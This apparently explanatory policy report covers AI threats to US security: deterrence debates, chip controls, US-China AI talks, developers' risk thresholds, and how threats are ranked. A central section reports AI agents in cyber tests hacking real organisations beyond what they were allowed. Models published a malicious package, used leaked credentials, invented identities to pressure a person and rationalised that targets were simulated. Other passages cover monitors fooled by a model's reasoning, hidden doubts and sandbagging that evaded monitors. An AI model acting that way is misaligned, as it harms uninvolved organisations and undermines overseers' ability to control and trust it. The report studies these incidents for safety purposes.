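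"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects both a voluntary halt to AI development and a crash programme to build superintelligence first. It argues that rivals would not keep to a halt, because armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger it and nobody could check who had stopped. It also argues that a crash programme, like the wartime Manhattan Project, would be visible from space and would invite the kind of attack it was meant to prevent.

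One objection is that the balance depends on AI projects staying easy to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers made their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. But companies need better security for other reasons, such as keeping criminals out. Brundage cites RAND's finding that frontier developers were years away from reliably stopping skilled state hackers, and a developer that closed this gap would weaken MAIM.

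The timing of a strike is a harder problem. A government can see incoming missiles, but it has no equally clear signal that a particular training run will produce superintelligence. It may attack a company making an office assistant if it strikes too early, and if it waits too long, the developer may have copied the finished model to other places. Inspectors could help distinguish a training run for superintelligence from an ordinary one. The three authors suggest using AI systems to examine a rival's code and report only whether it broke the rules, without revealing its secrets, though they describe this technology as speculative.

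The proposal also relies on both secrecy and openness. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which *Superintelligence Strategy* counts as useful cover for saboteurs. But a threat deters only if the other side knows about it. A laboratory whose model performs poorly might blame a foreign attack that never happened, or miss one that did. Mueller argues that a state cannot credibly threaten to punish sabotage if it may never find out who was responsible.

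Supporters of MAIM can answer that nuclear deterrence had similar faults and still held. Among other remedies, they propose explaining the escalation ladder to rivals in advance, building large data centres far from cities, and improving cyberattacks so that states don't need to use missiles. However, nuclear deterrence relied on threatening retaliation for an attack, whereas MAIM may require a state to attack first. The United States would also be the most likely target because it leads in AI.

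### Chips, copied models and faster research

The United States' clearest advantage is in chips. Developers use chips to train and run models, so a country with more of them can run more AI agents. Even if China copied an American model, it would need computing power to use it on a large scale. Brundage expects computing power, more than access to ideas, to limit countries that trail the United States.

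The United States uses export controls to try to preserve that advantage. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy with a licence. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, partly to stop Chinese organisations from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chips, and was "probably many years behind".

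The shortage of orders could mean either that the controls are working or that China is reducing its dependence on American suppliers. According to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*, ten Chinese buyers had clearance for H200s in May, but deliveries had stalled. China objects to the controls, and the dispute was still unresolved in November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

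China is much closer to the United States in AI models than in chips. Its best open-weight models trail the leading closed models by only months. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, helps explain how China can keep up with fewer chips, because it takes far less computing power than developing the same abilities independently. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An American company can close such accounts, but it cannot easily sell a model to the public while hiding the model's answers from competitors.

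AI-assisted research could make the gap grow again. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if these copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. At that rate, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of work at today's speed. A rival that expected this would have a stronger reason to steal the model or attack early.

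Some acceleration has already begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic*, published in November 2026, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. This is a problem for Kreps's hope of an open race, because companies have the strongest reason to hide the progress their rivals most want to know about.

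Beijing also fears that American firms will develop powerful cyber tools and deny them to China, leaving Chinese telecoms and infrastructure exposed, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep its strongest models from foreign nationals. Beijing could see this as preparation for an attack, even if Washington sees it as keeping a dangerous tool out of the wrong hands.

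### Is falling behind or racing the greater danger?

The Trump administration mainly fears falling behind. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. People who share this view add that an American pause would not stop China, and that a government with superintelligence and total surveillance might make its rule permanent, in which case the United States could not undo the loss later.

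Those who fear the race itself reply that an uncontrolled AI would be a disaster for the winner too. They also doubt that coming second would be fatal, for much the same reasons that Fearon doubts a disarming strike. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that officials in a race might accept a more than 10% risk of losing control. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly thought that no one should accept more than a three-in-a-million chance of the first atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere.

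The disagreement comes down to a comparison. Racing makes sense if

fall in the chance of rival dominance × harm from dominance > rise in the chance of disaster × harm from disaster

As an invented example, suppose racing lowers the chance that a rival dominates from 20% to 10% but raises the chance of disaster from 5% to 10%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, racing is the better choice, because it removes 10 points of risk and adds 5. If a disaster is three times as bad, the added risk counts as 15 points, and racing is the worse choice. Nobody can measure these quantities well, so careful people can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether to race.

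The comparison also assumes that the rival's behaviour stays the same. Racing would bring much less benefit if China would slow down whenever the United States did, but slowing down could leave the United States worse off if China would respond by speeding up. The choice between racing and slowing down therefore depends heavily on whether the two governments can make promises that each can check.

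### What Washington and Beijing have said to each other

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was narrow and included no way to check how either country used AI in its command systems.

Donald Trump and Xi went little further in Beijing in May 2026, and they signed nothing. Trump said they had discussed "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Next Web. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that China announced a dialogue on AI afterwards, while the United States had issued no similar statement.

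Both governments confirmed a dialogue when Xi visited Washington in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) also lists a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a next exchange on AI, scheduled for November. The two countries' armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts valued the working groups as a way to keep problems from escalating.

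An incident channel could be useful if, for example, an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese company. A quick explanation might persuade Beijing that it was not under attack. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or how much each side would have to tell the other. A government that had lost control of its best model might also hesitate to tell a rival.

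The two leaders still disagreed about limits on the technology. At the September summit, Xi said that AI should always be under human control. Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took as a sign of continued opposition to guardrails. When they met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi repeated the call for cooperation on safety. Trump rejected global rules, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

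The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. China's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement, only that Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

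Bessent has described the agreement as covering "any military decisions" and, elsewhere, as covering only the launch of a "major military operation". Under the narrower version, a general could order an attack and leave drones to choose every target. Neither version would slow the development of stronger models, and Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition between the two countries.

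A fuller treaty would be difficult to enforce. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the RAND collection, explain that civilian and military AI are often the same, so inspectors would need access to both economic and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel, which would require military systems to carry recognisable features such as special hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts. These features could make some weapons easier to identify, but a government would still have to trust that its rival was not hiding others.

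### Calls to slow down

In 2026, pressure to slow the race also came from people in it. In a July open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

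Amodei set out a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The government would require risk assessments and outside testing, and could block dangerous training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The leading companies could indeed afford testing that a small competitor could not. But the plan would also restrict the AI-assisted research in which those companies are furthest ahead, so self-interest does not fully explain it.

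Critics more worried about China can argue that a 90-day wait could use up much of the American lead if China did not match it. By one estimate, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the closed models by 93 days. But the lead may be larger if unreleased American models are counted, and Chinese developers who rely on distillation would also have to wait longer for new American models to copy.

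## AI systems that cause harm without being directed to

In 2026, AI models from four American developers broke into the systems of real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. The models were taking tests of their hacking skills, and most of the tests were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Some analysts conclude that AI itself belongs on the list of threats, alongside the people who use it. Others see the break-ins as engineering mistakes, which become more likely when competition leaves less time for testing.

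### Three kinds of undirected harm

A malfunctioning system does its job incorrectly. For example, Grok gave voters false ballot deadlines, and a targeting program might mistake a tractor for a tank. Engineers can treat these cases like other product faults.

A system can also pursue its assigned task by unauthorised means. An agent told to cut a company's computing bill might delete the backups. Greater capability makes a malfunction less likely, but it can make this kind of harm worse, because a more capable agent finds more ways around an obstacle.

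Finally, a system might pursue goals nobody gave it, such as staying in operation or acquiring money. RAND's "artificial entities" are of this kind.

An AI agent might steal passwords because it has goals of its own or only because it is trying to finish its task, and an outsider might not be able to tell which. One test is to let the agent give up the task without penalty. If it was only trying to finish the task, it should stop. The test cannot prove that an agent has no hidden goals, since an agent that has them might also stop to avoid suspicion.

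### Anthropic's four cases

All four cases happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a hacker must break into a machine to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. The testing company Irregular built the exercises around fictional companies. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The instructions did not say which systems were off limits, and Anthropic had turned off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

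In an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In four runs, the model failed to get the name from the intended target, then found a real company with almost the same name and attacked it. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' email addresses, read their chat histories and apparently deleted an account. The model wrote that the website was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. Anthropic concluded in September that the model had been reckless, because it almost never questioned whether it had permission.

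Claude Mythos 5 was assigned to hack another fictional company. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, expecting the company to install it. Registering required an email address, so the model looked for a phone number and tried to find money to pay for one, then settled on a free email provider. PyPI removed the package within an hour of publication, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

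Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided that the internet was simulated. Anthropic later showed the evidence from the run to fresh copies of the model, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems, but the original model had clearly reached that conclusion only about 1% of the time. Anthropic called the original model's reasoning biased and considers the case the most worrying of the four.

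The test system automatically shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine, reached the internet, and spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. It wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then broke into an unrelated organisation's system, downloaded files and installed a program to control that system remotely. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name. Anthropic found that this model had also interpreted the evidence in a biased way, though it showed more concern about real harm than Mythos 5 did.

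The model may have stopped by luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions carried the same independent chance, the model would have needed about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of stopping. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have continued indefinitely.

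In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to quit, but another misconfiguration kept the command from working. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into an outside organisation's machine, took administrator control, changed settings to make access easier and read one person's private information. Anthropic has studied this case less closely, but worries about it less because the model kept trying to stop.

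Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, described the first three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which is a failure to make a model behave as its developers intend. By September, Anthropic had decided that the cases were also alignment failures. It said that it should not have made strong claims about what the models believed based only on what the models wrote.

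### Google, Meta and others

Irregular also tested Google's Gemini in May. It asked the model to retrieve information from a fictional company's software, but a real company had the same name and the test had an unintended internet connection. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one company's system and used publicly available credentials in two other cases. Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that the model reportedly took no information.

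Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google concluded the incidents had caused no damage and were not a case of misalignment. The fact that Gemini stopped gives that conclusion some support, but Google has published much less evidence than Anthropic. Anthropic first reached a similar conclusion, which closer examination did not support.

Meta disclosed its case in early August. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that a misconfiguration in Irregular's testing let a Meta model reach the internet, where it exploited a security flaw in another company's service. Meta blamed the misconfiguration and promised a report after its investigation. In its first account, Meta said little about the model's instructions or the damage.

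A case at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search its own records. OpenAI had told its models to pursue advanced attacks in an isolated environment. The models broke out through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The Claude models did not have to break out because their connection was already open.

In August, AISI reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during its tests. One agent invented online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and it contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it.

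Not every evaluator has reported this problem. After a first scan of its own tests, METR (2026), an independent evaluator, said it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### Reckless pursuit of a task

Anthropic replayed parts of its first three cases with small changes to find out what would have stopped the models.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | Continued about 45% of the time, much as before |
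| Mythos 5 | Stated outright that a machine was on the public internet | Always dropped its original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays |
| Internal research model | Inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real | Always stopped, compared with 5.5% before |
| Internal research model | Offered a way to quit without penalty when the target disappeared | Always quit within four turns |
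| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was an established business | Still engaged the target 67% of the time, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice forbidding access | Engaged the target 23% of the time, mostly just to read pages or data |
| Opus 4.7 | Told it directly that access was prohibited | Never engaged the target |

These results much better fit a system pursuing its task by unauthorised means than one with a plan to act against people. A model with a plan of its own would have had little reason to quit when offered the chance. Anthropic found no sign that the models coordinated with one another, sought anything beyond the flag or tried to evade oversight.

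However, the models needed very clear instructions. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when it had just read the reminder, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since. A company that states its rules once at the start of a long job may therefore get less protection than it expects.

Two findings suggest that developers cannot rely on a model's written reasoning to rule out a hidden goal, though neither shows that one exists. Mythos 5's answers acknowledged possible real-world harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described them as private, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text also gave weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down, but Anthropic considers those tools inconclusive because they can invent things.

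The small number of cases is weak evidence of how often models would act this way. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious, but only about 2% of those transcripts showed any sign of internet access. When Anthropic recreated the conditions in a simulation, with a task that the model could complete only by leaving the permitted area, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%, and only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

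Training probably explains part of the difference. Anthropic had built exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible, but left them out of the final version of Mythos 5. The company had weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version trained without them more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, none of eight standard Claude models attacked, but a version that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks attacked in 38% of runs.

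### Is AI a threat actor?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) has a section headed "AI as a threat actor" in its chapter on intent and capability. The main argument for the label is that an agent poses much the same problem as a human intruder if it chooses a victim, works for a day or more and tries another route when one fails. There may also be nobody to deter, because the person who started the agent did not want the attack.

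Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA and US Cyber Command, gives a more dangerous example in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. A non-state group might lose control of its AI agents, which then attack a poorly protected service such as water or food supply. The group would have started the operation without choosing the final target.

Treating AI as a threat actor means defending against agents much as companies defend against untrustworthy employees. Developers would give each agent only the access it needs, specify what it may touch, monitor its actions in real time and make sure it can quit. Monitoring appears to work. Anthropic says its new monitors, which can halt a run immediately, reliably catch the behaviour in these cases.

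Another of its monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A monitor should therefore assess an agent's actions separately from the agent's explanation of them.

Sceptics think the label distracts from the role of people and ordinary security. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story". His *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* drew the same lessons from Anthropic's disclosure. Analysts quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* point out that the hacks would not have happened without prompting. The Claude and Gemini models mostly exploited weak or exposed passwords and other basic faults, which human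 attackers also exploit.

Much of the policy work still concentrates on human attackers. In 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a report by Caleb Withers on how future AI could give attackers an advantage over defenders. Deliberate campaigns by spies and extortionists have so far done far more known damage than the test incidents. Calling a model the attacker could also help its developer avoid blame for a badly built test.

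Proper isolation would have prevented Anthropic's four cases, as the sceptics say. But isolation failed at several companies, and what happened next depended on the model. Gemini stopped when it identified real companies, while Opus 4.7 continued after describing its target as real. Security teams can reasonably plan for agents as possible intruders without assuming hostile intent.

### Attribution, liability and escalation

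Investigators usually attribute a cyberattack by tracing the computers and tools involved and asking who would benefit. When an AI system attacks without being directed to, the computers may belong to a respectable testing company, and nobody may benefit. Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta entered outside systems during tests run by a contractor, Irregular. Victims who shared their evidence with each other might have mistaken Irregular's errors for a coordinated campaign.

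Attribution depends on the developer coming forward, because the best evidence is the developer's transcript. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions. Google learned of its cases in late July but did not think they required public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google confirmed them in September after a newspaper report. A government could also exploit the uncertainty by ordering an attack and blaming a runaway agent.

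Legal responsibility is unclear for similar reasons. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. A prosecutor would struggle to show that a developer intended to access the computers of a company it had never heard of. The victim could sue for negligence instead, but a court would have to divide the blame between the developer, the tester and whoever ran the agent. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, which would make the blame harder to divide.

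The consequences could be much worse if the agent were working for a government. Just Security warns that rogue agents conducting cyber operations against real targets could cause collateral damage, disrupt other American operations and lead to direct military confrontation. For example, a US contractor's agent with orders to disable a criminal group's server might follow a connection into a Chinese telephone network. Chinese officials would see an American intrusion into critical infrastructure and have to decide how to respond before they knew whether anyone had ordered it.

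Washington could use the planned channel for AI incidents to explain what happened. Showing Beijing the agent's transcript would make the explanation more credible, but it would also reveal the original operation and the agent's methods. Even then, Chinese officials might doubt that the transcript was genuine or complete.

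## How the threats are ranked

Efforts to counter runaway AI agents, man-made pandemics and drone swarms compete for the same money, testers and official attention. People who agree on the facts may still rank these threats differently because they disagree about what makes one more urgent than another.

### Ways of setting priorities

| Method | What it measures | What it favours | What it can neglect |
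|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood times severity | Average loss per year | Frequent losses and very large ones | How uncertain the estimates are |
| Nearness in time | How soon harm could come | Hacking, fraud, propaganda | Dangers that need years of preparation |
| Uplift | What AI adds to existing tools | Help for novices | Old dangers that remain large |
| Irreversibility | Whether a country could recover | Pandemics, nuclear war, loss of control | Repeated smaller losses |
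| Danger thresholds | Whether a model has a defined ability | Abilities that tests can measure | Harms that build up slowly |

These methods often produce different rankings. Data theft ranks near the top by how soon it could happen, since criminals already use AI for it, but low by irreversibility, because most victims recover. Nuclear war is among the worst outcomes, but AI may be of little help to a bomb-maker who lacks uranium. In their yearly threat assessment, the intelligence agencies mostly rank threats by how soon they could happen, while AI companies mostly use thresholds.

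### A worked example

Ranking threats by multiplying likelihood by severity can produce a result that depends on a number nobody knows, although it looks like the most neutral method. As an invented example, suppose that each year the United States faces a 50% chance of a $10 billion cyber loss and a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion pandemic.

| Threat | Yearly chance | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss |
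|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 50% | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Pandemic | 0.1% | $10 trillion | $10 billion |
| Pandemic, if ten times less likely | 0.01% | $10 trillion | $1 billion |

The pandemic is twice as important as the cyberattack if its annual probability is 0.1%, but only a fifth as important if it is 0.01%. The two are equally important at 0.05%, or one pandemic every 2,000 years on average.

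Going 80 years without such a pandemic would hardly help us tell which figure is right, because the chance of that is about 92% if the annual risk is 0.1% and about 99% if it is 0.01%. AI also changes the odds, so the past may be a poor guide even where there is plenty of data. Cyber losses are easier to estimate because they happen often, though victims conceal some of them.

Expected loss also counts a dollar lost in a catastrophe the same as any other dollar. The country could absorb a $10 billion loss, but $10 trillion is about a third of its yearly output, and a pandemic would kill people as well. Someone who gives extra weight to losses that a country might not recover from could put the pandemic first even at a probability of 0.01%.

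Extra money is not always best spent on the largest threat. If $1 billion would halve the chance of the cyber loss but only cut the pandemic risk from 0.1% to 0.09%, spending it on the cyber threat would save $2.5 billion a year on average, compared with $1 billion for the pandemic threat.

### The companies' thresholds

AI companies avoid some of these estimates by testing models for dangerous abilities. They promise stronger safeguards once a model's abilities pass a set threshold.

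OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit rules for choosing which dangers to track. A danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that people could not cause the same harm with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The hypothetical $10 billion cyber loss would fall below this threshold, which is far higher than the one in California's law.

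Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, but sets no numerical limit. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models, sets "critical" levels for severe harm. In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

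| Domain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | High: helps novices make known weapons. Critical: helps experts make new ones, or makes one without human help | Separate thresholds for known and new weapons | A critical and a tracked level |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under study, no threshold | No threshold | Same levels as chemical and biological weapons |
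| Cyberattacks | High and Critical | No separate threshold | One critical level |
| AI that speeds up AI research | High and Critical | One threshold | Two critical levels |
| Loss of human control | Under study, no threshold | One threshold | A tracked level for stealth and awareness of its situation |
| Propaganda and manipulation | Outside the framework | No threshold | One exploratory critical level |
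| Conventional weapons | No threshold | No separate threshold | No threshold |

All three companies set thresholds for biological weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research, which could make the other dangers arrive sooner. Anthropic's research threshold is met if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if it observes that AI has doubled the rate of progress or expects that it will. In November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

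Google effectively ranks the threats in its recommendations for protecting models from theft. It recommends the same level of security for models that could help with cyberattacks, manipulation or weapons of mass destruction. It recommends stricter security for models that have substantially accelerated AI research, and the strictest for those that could fully automate it. In Google's view, a thief with enough computing power could use a model that fully automates AI research to quickly develop all the other dangerous abilities.

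A company may have no threshold for a danger it takes seriously. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, but it studies both without setting a threshold for either, partly because nobody can fully assess nuclear weapons development without classified information. Anthropic has no separate cyber threshold, yet it first released Mythos only to vetted organisations because of the model's hacking skills.

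### Why propaganda and conventional weapons are mostly outside

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, saying that it did not fit the criteria. The company argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and it handles political manipulation through its rules for users. Testers would also struggle to connect a model's persuasive ability with thousands of deaths.

Google, by contrast, set a capability level for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, but called the research "nascent". It does not recommend costly security for such models, because the harm would come more slowly and society could defend itself.

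None of the companies has published a comparable explanation for leaving out conventional weapons. One possible reason, based on OpenAI's criteria, is that guided drones already exist and a single strike rarely kills thousands of people. But many small improvements to conventional weapons could matter more in a war than an exotic weapon that is never built.

Anthropic acknowledges that hacking and biology are among the best-studied dangers, even though most modern conflict is conventional. After finding customers using Claude for weapons work, it added classifiers to block such requests. It also names weapons development in its threshold for automated research, but it currently tests only whether models can automate AI research.

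### What happens when a model crosses a line

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first serious test of the highest threshold, Critical. Under the company's 2025 framework, a model with Critical abilities needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, objected that the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be.

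On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra. It paused any internal work with the model if that work did not meet its new security requirements, and it began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. On September 1 OpenAI confirmed that Astra had Critical hacking abilities, and two days later it released the model to the public.

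The threshold changed what OpenAI did, but it delayed the release by less than a month. Whether that was long enough depends on how well the safeguards work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor and stays within its permitted tasks more reliably. It also reports that when testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without its monitors detecting it. A threshold depends on accurate tests, and a model that hid its abilities could be rated below the threshold when it was actually above it.

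### What the government's actions suggest

Governments seldom publish a full ranking of the threats, but their tests and budgets give some idea of how they rank them. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed its AI testing centre the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also examines foreign models for security flaws. Its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, so the centre treated propaganda as a risk in a Chinese developer's models.

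The White House's testing order of June 2026 is narrower and covers only hacking.

Ranking the threats by defence spending gives a different order. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, more than a thousand times the testing centre's yearly budget of $10 million. The comparison is imperfect because drones and ships cost more than tests, and because the Pentagon buys autonomous weapons both to use and to counter an enemy's. Still, the figures show that the government pays far more to compete in AI weapons than to find out what AI models can do.

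*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, is mainly about winning the AI race with other countries. Its security section calls for the government to test whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It also calls for federally funded laboratories to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. But the plan directs the government's standards institute to remove misinformation from its guide to managing AI risks, and it treats deepfakes mainly as a problem for courts, which might accept fake evidence.

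The presidential task force of October 2026 suggests that undirected harm now ranks higher among the threats than it did before. President Trump created the task force after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Its heads are the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Trump promised American leadership in AI but did not say what powers the group would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

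*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that within two weeks the group had told AI laboratories to report incidents, including rogue behaviour by their models, and had begun work on a 120-day schedule. If the 120 days began in mid-October, they end in February 2027. The group is also supposed to implement an accord between the White House and six developers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards. If he does, the companies would help decide which dangers count as threats.

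Members of Congress have proposed a wider range of measures. Bills introduced in 2025 include:

- **The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act**, which would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control and use by adversaries as weapons.
- **The Chip Security Act**, which would require exporters to track where advanced chips end up.
- **The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act**, which would require yearly assessments of how terrorists use the technology.
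- **The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act**, which would ban deceptive AI-made media about federal candidates.

The Senate committee's draft rules on autonomous weapons add another category. Together, the bills cover several dangers that the executive branch has played down. But a member can introduce a bill with almost no effort, so bills are weaker evidence of priorities than budgets.

### What experts say when asked to compare

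Surveys disagree about which threat comes first, partly because they ask different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They estimated the chance that various causes would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median answers were:

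| Cause | Specialists in that danger | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% |

The specialists ranked AI first, while the superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons first. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their views hardly converged. The specialists know more, but people who think a danger is large are also more likely to spend a career on it. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, and their skill may not extend to forecasts for 2100.

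*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One question, which not all of them answered, asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. False information such as deepfakes, which most companies leave out of their thresholds, came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion followed at 79%, and 73% said the same of AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. However, the question did not ask how many people each scenario might harm, and AI researchers are not specialists in propaganda or biology.

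The ranking also depends on the time horizon. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 experts from business, government and universities to rank global risks. They ranked "adverse outcomes" of AI 30th for the next two years but fifth for the next ten. Misinformation and disinformation ranked second for the next two years.

The closest estimate to the pandemic figure in the worked example comes from a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but further tests indicated that OpenAI's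 o3 already had. A fivefold increase like this could reverse a ranking, and the estimates behind it rest on expert judgement rather than a count of past attacks.

All four surveys predate the jump in hacking abilities and the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. None asked experts to rank the full range of AI threats to the United States.

### Do the rankings exaggerate?

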